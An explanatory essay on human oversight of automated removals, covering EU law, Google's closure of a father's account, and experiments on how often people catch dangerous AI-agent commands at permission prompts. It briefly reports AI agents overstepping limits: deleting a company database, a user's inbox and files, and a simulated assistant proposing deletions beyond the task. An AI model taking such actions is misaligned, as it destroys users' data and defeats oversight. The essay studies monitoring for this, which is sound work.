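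None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes systems that control access to essential services in this group and gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

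### What these laws leave out

The table applies these rules to four removals.

| Removal | GDPR Article 22 | Digital Services Act | AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benefits agency's software stops a payment | Applies if software alone decides | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| A large social network takes down a post | Applies only if software alone decides and the effect is serious | Reasons and a complaint procedure | Doesn't apply |
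| A private photo backup closes an account | Applies if software alone decides and the effect is serious | Reasons, but probably no complaint procedure | Doesn't apply |
| A disk cleaner or AI agent deletes its own user's file | Ordinarily doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Ordinarily doesn't apply |

The last row includes Summer Yue's inbox and the developer's files behind Windows junctions. Deleting someone's file isn't usually a decision about that person, so the owner has to rely on contract, consumer and product liability law, but software contracts often limit what the maker has to pay. EU consumer law gives buyers remedies when a digital product doesn't work as it should.

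The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let individuals claim compensation for destroyed data that they didn't use professionally. Someone who lost family photos to a defective disk cleaner might have a claim, though the photos would be hard to value. PocketOS would have no claim under these rules because its database was commercial. The rules also exclude free, open-source software developed outside a business. All of these laws determine who pays after a loss, and they don't generally require a program to ask before it deletes something.

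### The father and the medical photographs

The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes how software flagged the photos, a person reviewed them, and the father appealed twice. He still lost his account, although the police found that he had committed no crime.

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom the newspaper calls Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track the problem. A nurse then asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation. Mark's phone automatically backed up the photos to Google.

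Google's software flagged Mark's photos. Older detection tools look for copies of known abuse images, so they would have found no match. Google's tool, developed in 2018, also recognises new images, so it can find victims nobody has identified yet. In 2021, the US centre that receives such reports alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims. A missed image may leave a child with an abuser, whereas a disk cleaner that leaves a doubtful file alone does little harm. The reporter, who saw Mark's photos, found it understandable that Google had flagged them.

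A moderator would then have checked whether the photos met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers could recognise medical conditions, and it later said that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness. But they could not tell from the photos that a nurse had asked for them.

Two days after Mark took the photos, Google disabled his account. It searched the account for other material, and the digital-rights group EFF says employees looked through his entire collection of family photos. Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and pictures. Google also provided his phone service, so he lost his phone number and could no longer get the security codes he needed to log in to other accounts.

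Mark gave Google the missing context when he explained the infection on an appeal form. A few days later, Google refused to restore the account and didn't say why. The police investigated and closed the case, but the investigator couldn't reach Mark because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark appealed again with the police report, and Google refused again.

Google told the newspaper that its search had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it but thought it was probably a recording of his wife and son one morning. He couldn't check, because the video was in the account he had lost. A father in Houston had almost the same experience the day after Mark's troubles began, and he didn't get his account back either.

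Google's handling of the appeals is harder to defend than the original decision. The moderator had to judge the photos without knowing why Mark had taken them, but whoever handled the appeals had his explanation and eventually the police findings. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably not have helped a European in his position, because a human took part in the decision. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which came later, would at least entitle that person to the facts Google relied on. Google could have limited the harm by blocking the disputed images and letting Mark download his emails and contacts while the police investigated.

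### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. They include the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions and a Washington State law that allows some uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". He argues that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably provide this oversight, and that by assuming they can, the policies make it acceptable for governments to use faulty algorithms. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning from the researcher Johannes Walter, who says too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

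Human review can reduce software's errors and still leave people worse off than before the software was introduced. In an invented example, a benefits agency ends 10,000 payments a year, and its caseworkers get 3% of these decisions wrong, which affects 300 people. The agency then buys software that gets 6% wrong, affecting 600 people, and has caseworkers review the results. If they catch 30% of the errors, 420 people still lose their payments wrongly, 120 more than before. If the agency could buy the software only because the law accepts a human reviewer as a safeguard, the rule has harmed those additional 120 people a year.

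If the error rates were reversed, the software would make 300 mistakes and reviewers would reduce them to 210, while the caseworkers alone would make 600. Green's objection is therefore strongest when an agency adopts a poor system and relies on the reviewer to make up for it. He acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, but he also cites high error rates in systems that governments have used for policing, education and welfare.

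### Who gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human overseer with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure after an accident, which protects the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they believed too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, and the reading they used instead was misleading. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about a clogged pipe. Even so, early headlines mainly blamed human error.

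In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her correctly, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may have been looking at her phone, so she wasn't necessarily blameless, but Uber had given her the job of watching a car drive itself and taking over at the last moment, which people do badly.

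Permission prompts can shift blame in the same way. Elish describes a 2015 proposal by Tesla for drivers to "sign off" on a lane change by clicking the turn signal, so that the driver remained responsible for a manoeuvre the car had chosen. When an agent deletes a folder after its user presses "Allow", the log records that the user approved the deletion, even if the prompt didn't show what was in the folder. Some Linux users blamed Linus Sebastian for typing APT's confirmation phrase, although a faulty package catalogue had put his desktop on the list of packages to remove.

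Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and she doesn't claim that every automated system produces a scapegoat. When a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer and not the technicians, because months of inquiries had traced the accidents to the software before the press reported them. Elish doesn't oppose automation either, and credits it with making air travel significantly safer.

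### What an overseer needs

One reply to both critics is that reviewers need real authority to overrule the software. An employee who can confirm a closure alone but needs a manager's signature to reverse it has a reason to confirm. Article 14 of the AI Act gives overseers of high-risk systems the means to override the output, but this will achieve little if their employers penalise them for doing so.

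Reviewers also need time. A reviewer who has to decide 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, too little to read a long explanation and check it against an account's history. An employer who sets that quota should answer for the mistakes it causes, since the reviewer didn't choose the quota.

Training helps reviewers recognise errors, but they also need the relevant facts. Google's moderators had guidance based on advice from paediatricians, but this didn't help Mark because they didn't have the nurse's request. For removals like his, the reviewer may need to hear from the account owner before the company makes the closure final.

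Green proposes that a government agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm until it had approval. He doesn't want governments to give up algorithms altogether, or to drop human oversight and rely on software alone.

An agency could collect that evidence by taking 100 cases in which it knows the software was wrong to end payments, mixing them into 2,000 ordinary cases, and counting how many of those 100 decisions its reviewers reverse. The reviewers' rate of agreement with the software wouldn't be enough, because 99% agreement could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. If the reviewers reversed only 30 of the 100, the agency would know, before it harmed anyone, that their approval offered little protection.

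Under Green's proposal, an agency could not use an algorithm without good evidence that the algorithm improves its decisions and that its oversight works, even if a person signed off on every case. Green designed this process for public bodies, and a private platform has no equivalent public approval to seek. A regulator could still require large platforms to run such a test and publish the results.

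## How often people catch a wrong removal

Asking a person before deleting a file protects it only if that person notices when the deletion is wrong. In the earlier disk cleaner example, asking was worthwhile only if the reviewer caught more than 20% of wrong deletions. Experiments with AI agents have produced catch rates from about 5% to 76%.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

The lowest rates come from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because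 only the displayed text had changed.

Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The margin of error for the human figure is about two percentage points.

Anthropic also reported how often the tester and the classifier disagreed. Its totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
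| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. If people and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16. The dangerous commands that the classifier missed apparently tended to look harmless to people too. Willison pointed out that auto mode would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Adding a human reviewer like these testers would have lowered that only to 10.4%.

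Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The difference looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

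The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they might have approved destructive commands that they would refuse on their own laptops. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. The rate at which people catch wrong removals in real use could therefore be higher or lower than in the test. Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison. It gives no separate figure for deletion and doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands.

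### Eighteen requests in a simulated day

People without software backgrounds did much better in a different kind of test. Yan (2026) asked 113 US residents to supervise a simulated assistant for one scripted day in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. It proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the task required. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One of these was to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

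One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model first reviewed the actions, allowed some and passed the rest to the participant. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
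|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 142 of 238 (60%) | 166 of 308 (54%) | 97 of 245 (40%) |
| Refusals when asked about deleting the timesheet | 22 of 34 (65%) | 28 of 44 (64%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The 54% for automated review also measures how often people caught overreaching actions. The model could not block anything, so it sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants for approval, and they approved almost half. If the model had blocked every action it sent them, it would have stopped all seven, but also three that the task required, including booking the user's ride to the airport.

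Standing rules gave the weakest protection, although Yan had expected them to give people more control. After adjustment for the order and type of action, the rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the difference from approval of every action remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

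Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. Some participants had told Yan before the task that the assistant should never take a certain kind of action, but then chose "ask" for that category. When the assistant later asked to take one of those actions, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

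It's unclear why this group approved so much. People with "never" rules didn't receive prompts in the categories those rules covered, so the remaining prompts may have gone to more permissive participants. But the 40% in the table already includes the actions that "never" rules blocked, so this selection can't explain the whole difference. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group later without random assignment, but the 94 participants originally assigned at random gave a similar result.

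Approving an overreaching action wasn't always a mistake. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action allowed it, and many of them may have found the call useful. Excluding that call, the group stopped 68% of the overreach. They refused only about 6% of the actions that the task required, so they weren't refusing everything.

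Participants in Yan's study were not especially cautious about deletion. In the group that judged every action, 12 of 34 people let the assistant permanently delete the timesheet. The same number let it buy $12 of travel insurance, read their bank transactions, and read their private messages. Practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues described themselves as more careful. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 69.2% said they are less likely to allow an agent to delete files. Experienced users may be more careful about deletion, or people may overstate their caution. Participants in Yan's study may also have been less careful because the timesheet wasn't theirs.

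The participants felt about equally in control in all three groups. An interface can therefore reassure its users without protecting them.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

One possible reason Yan's participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers is that dangerous requests were more prevalent in Yan's study, at 7 in 18. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, so for someone who had already answered 50 prompts, the prevalence was about 1 in 51.

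People tend to miss things that rarely appear. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this with a simulated baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 12% of cancers when cancer was common among the images, and 30% of the same cancers when it was as rare as in ordinary screening. Detection fell more sharply in a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92% of illegal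 items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People looking for rare targets make fewer correct detections and raise fewer false alarms, according to Cox (2026) in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. This suggests that they require more evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. Trying harder helps little, because people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how rarity affects their search, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

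Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands might similarly look at the next one more briefly and need a stronger reason to refuse it. This could explain the gap between the two studies, but neither study tested it. Finding a knife in a crowded X-ray image is also a different task from reading a line of text. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, rarity lowered the detection rate by 23 percentage points, only half of the 46-point gap between Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants.

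Yan's own results don't show that people catch more overreach when it is more common. Automated review removed eight harmless requests, which raised the share of overreach among the prompts from 39% to 70%, yet participants stopped slightly less of it. Prevalence could still matter, because both shares are far above the levels at which people usually miss rare targets. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were unsafe, but people with a conventional prompt stopped only 45% of the unsafe ones, which suggests that other things matter too. Those prompts often left out the facts that made a request unsafe, whereas Yan's assistant described its actions in plain sentences.

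Another explanation is that the prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers while they were busy with code. Yan's participants only had to judge the assistant's actions, and took about eight seconds per decision when they judged every action. They had also just answered questions about whether an assistant should delete an old record or read private messages without being asked. That probably alerted them to the kinds of overreach they were about to see.

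An experiment could separate these explanations by showing four groups the same dangerous deletion. The first two groups would do the same coding work and see the deletion as their 50th prompt. Half of the first group's earlier prompts would also be dangerous, while all of the second group's would be harmless. Any difference between these groups would come from prevalence, because both had answered the same number of prompts. The third group would do the same coding work but see the deletion fifth, after four harmless prompts, which would isolate the effect of answering many prompts. The fourth would judge the second group's prompts without writing any code.

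About 40 people in each group would probably be enough to detect a difference as large as 45% versus 15%. Hossain and colleagues call for studies that vary how common violations are, because they expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

### Habituation and automation bias

In 2015, Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed computer security warnings, using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Activity in regions that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetitions.

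Less brain activity doesn't prove that people make worse decisions, so the group later tested behaviour too. In work published in 2018, they used brain imaging and eye tracking to follow people through a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their phones and received warnings about the permissions some apps requested. They heeded these warnings less as the weeks passed.

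Many professional testers have answered similar prompts before, so if attention starts to fall at the second warning, even their first prompts in Anthropic's experiment may have come too late to measure fresh attention. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, a figure the researchers think is probably an underestimate. Just under half said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approve them by default.

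Warnings can still work on a large scale. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study covered more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, they continued past a third of Firefox's and 70% of Chrome's. Such large differences between similar warnings suggest that design matters, although the browsers also had different users.

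A browser warning has some advantages over a permission prompt. It fills the window, appears fairly rarely, and often concerns a website the user can do without, while refusing an agent's command holds up work the user has asked for. Akhawe and Felt measured how often people heeded warnings, not how often they were right to do so. Many warnings about insecure connections are false alarms, so some people who ignored them were right to.

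Mistakes are also harder to catch at a permission prompt because the user is checking a program that is usually right. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared students doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to report a problem, the students who had its help were more likely to miss the problem than those who didn't. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

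Both errors can also happen when people delete files. If a disk cleaner labels 38 of 40 files "safe to delete", the user may check only the other two and miss a wanted recording among the 38. If it recommends deleting a folder called "Thesis", some users may follow the recommendation despite the name.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency, in which people monitor a machine too little, arises mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. This fits the difference between Anthropic's busy testers and Yan's undistracted participants. Complacency affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. If so, adding "Please review carefully" to a prompt is unlikely to help.

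### When a person has the last word over a program

A catch rate measures only one part of a decision. People might still improve the overall result if they know when to trust the software. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did on tasks such as judging images and spotting fake reviews.

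On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues measured the gap with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A value of 0.5 is considered medium. Negative values in the table mean the combination did worse than the comparison.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
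|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating text or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

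Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. In one, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. People who saw the system's answers reached 69%, which was worse than the system alone. In the other, the AI classified birds with 73% accuracy, while people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the software.

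Approving or refusing a deletion is a choice between fixed options, the kind of task in which combinations did worse. Whether involving a person helps probably depends on whether the person or the software is better at judging the particular file. An owner deciding which photos to keep resembles the people who classified birds, while a beginner deciding whether svchost.exe is a virus is closer to those who judged the hotel reviews.

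The comparison is limited because in more than 95% of the combinations studied, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so they could overrule a correct answer. If a harness runs a command only when both the person and the classifier allow it, adding the person can't increase the number of dangerous commands that get through, though it may increase the number of safe ones refused. Under that rule, Anthropic's testers would have added six correct refusals. If they could have overruled auto mode, they might have allowed many of the 800 commands that they approved but it blocked, though a message explaining the block might have made some of them reconsider.

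Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before current AI agents, and most used simpler systems. In these experiments, explanations and statements of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Hossain and colleagues' screens did seem to help, but they gave reviewers facts they had lacked about the action, whereas an explanation may give only the AI's reasons for its answer.

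Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Only ten of the papers included feedback to participants on whether their decisions had been right. Without feedback, people and AI together did somewhat worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.17). With feedback, they did somewhat better (*g* = 0.12), though neither result differs clearly from zero.

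The contrast was clearer in studies that also gave people the AI's explanations. Without feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31), but with feedback it tended to do better (0.30). The second estimate is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues used the same data, so their paper reinterprets the original result and does not independently replicate it.

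People need prompt and accurate feedback to learn from their mistakes, and feedback on deletions is often neither. Someone who wrongly approves the removal of a video may not look for it until two years later. By then, they have approved thousands of other deletions and have no reason to connect the loss with any particular approval.

### Why a rejection rate is not a catch rate

Anthropic sees the 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code as a sign that many users approve by reflex. But it also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which careful users would approve too.

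Suppose 20 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. Anna reads every prompt and refuses all 20, along with 280 harmless commands that she doesn't need. Ben refuses 300 prompts at random, so on average he stops fewer than one dangerous one. Both refuse 3% of prompts, but Anna's catch rate is 100% and Ben's averages 3%.

More generally, if *s* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, and *h* and *g* are again the catch rate and the share of safe actions refused, the rejection rate is

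*sh* + (1 − *s*)*g*.

When *s* is 0.2%, the first term can't exceed 0.2 percentage points, however attentive the reviewer is. The rejection rate then depends almost entirely on how often people refuse safe actions. A reviewer with perfect judgement would approve 99.8% of these prompts, and would look more careless than one who approved 97%.

A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. The rise to 97% might mean that users had become less careful, that the agents proposed fewer bad commands, or that the harness asked for approval of different ones.

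Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for individual prompts, which shows that many people read plans closely enough to want something different. But as with individual prompts, the rejection rate doesn't measure how often people catch harmful plans. Someone may reject a harmless plan because it uses the wrong database or leaves out a feature. If one plan in 20 would cause harm, rejecting every harmful plan would account for only five of the 39 percentage points. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were harmful, or how many harmful ones users approved.

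### What raises the catch rate

Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen raised the catch rate from 45% to 76% by giving people better information, the largest improvement so far in an experiment on approving agents' actions. It also made the task more tiring, with participants rating their workload at 43 out of 100, compared with 27 for the conventional prompt, so the benefit might shrink over a full day of approvals.

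Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation. Anderson, Vance and colleagues tested warnings that varied in ways such as colour and layout, and people's attention to them fell less than it did to warnings that always looked the same. In the three-week phone experiment, people who saw varied warnings also continued to heed them more. But changing the appearance doesn't help someone who reads the warning and still can't tell what the command does.

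Reducing the number of requests should help if fatigue is the problem, as the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests. Yan's results show that this isn't enough on its own. Standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people approved a larger share of the overreaching requests they still received. Eighteen prompts may have been too few to tire anyone, in which case cutting the number would have done little to reduce fatigue.

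Another option is to make dangerous cases less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only attempt that increased detection was periodically giving people a burst of images in which targets were common and telling them whether their answers were right. It also led to more false alarms.

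A harness could occasionally display a fake request to delete an important folder, then tell the user whether they answered correctly. Nobody has shown that this would work for permission prompts, and the evidence from other fields is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into a breast-screening task was no better than having two people check each image. Fake requests would also increase the number of prompts, and users who learned to expect them might assume that a real one was another test.

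People also search better when they care about the result. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivated people missed fewer targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for finding rare targets improved detection, but how often a target appeared still mattered more than the reward. The owner of a folder may therefore catch more wrong removals than Anthropic's testers did, but not all of them.

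Reviewing plans combines several of these advantages. A plan usually describes the work in ordinary language, and there is one for a whole task instead of one for every command. The user also reads it before the agent starts, so there is no half-finished work to hurry back to. These are reasons to expect a higher catch rate, but nobody has put harmful steps into plans and counted how many people notice. A plan also can't include what the agent decides later. PocketOS's agent deleted the database in response to a credential problem it encountered while working, so a plan written at the start would probably not have mentioned the deletion.
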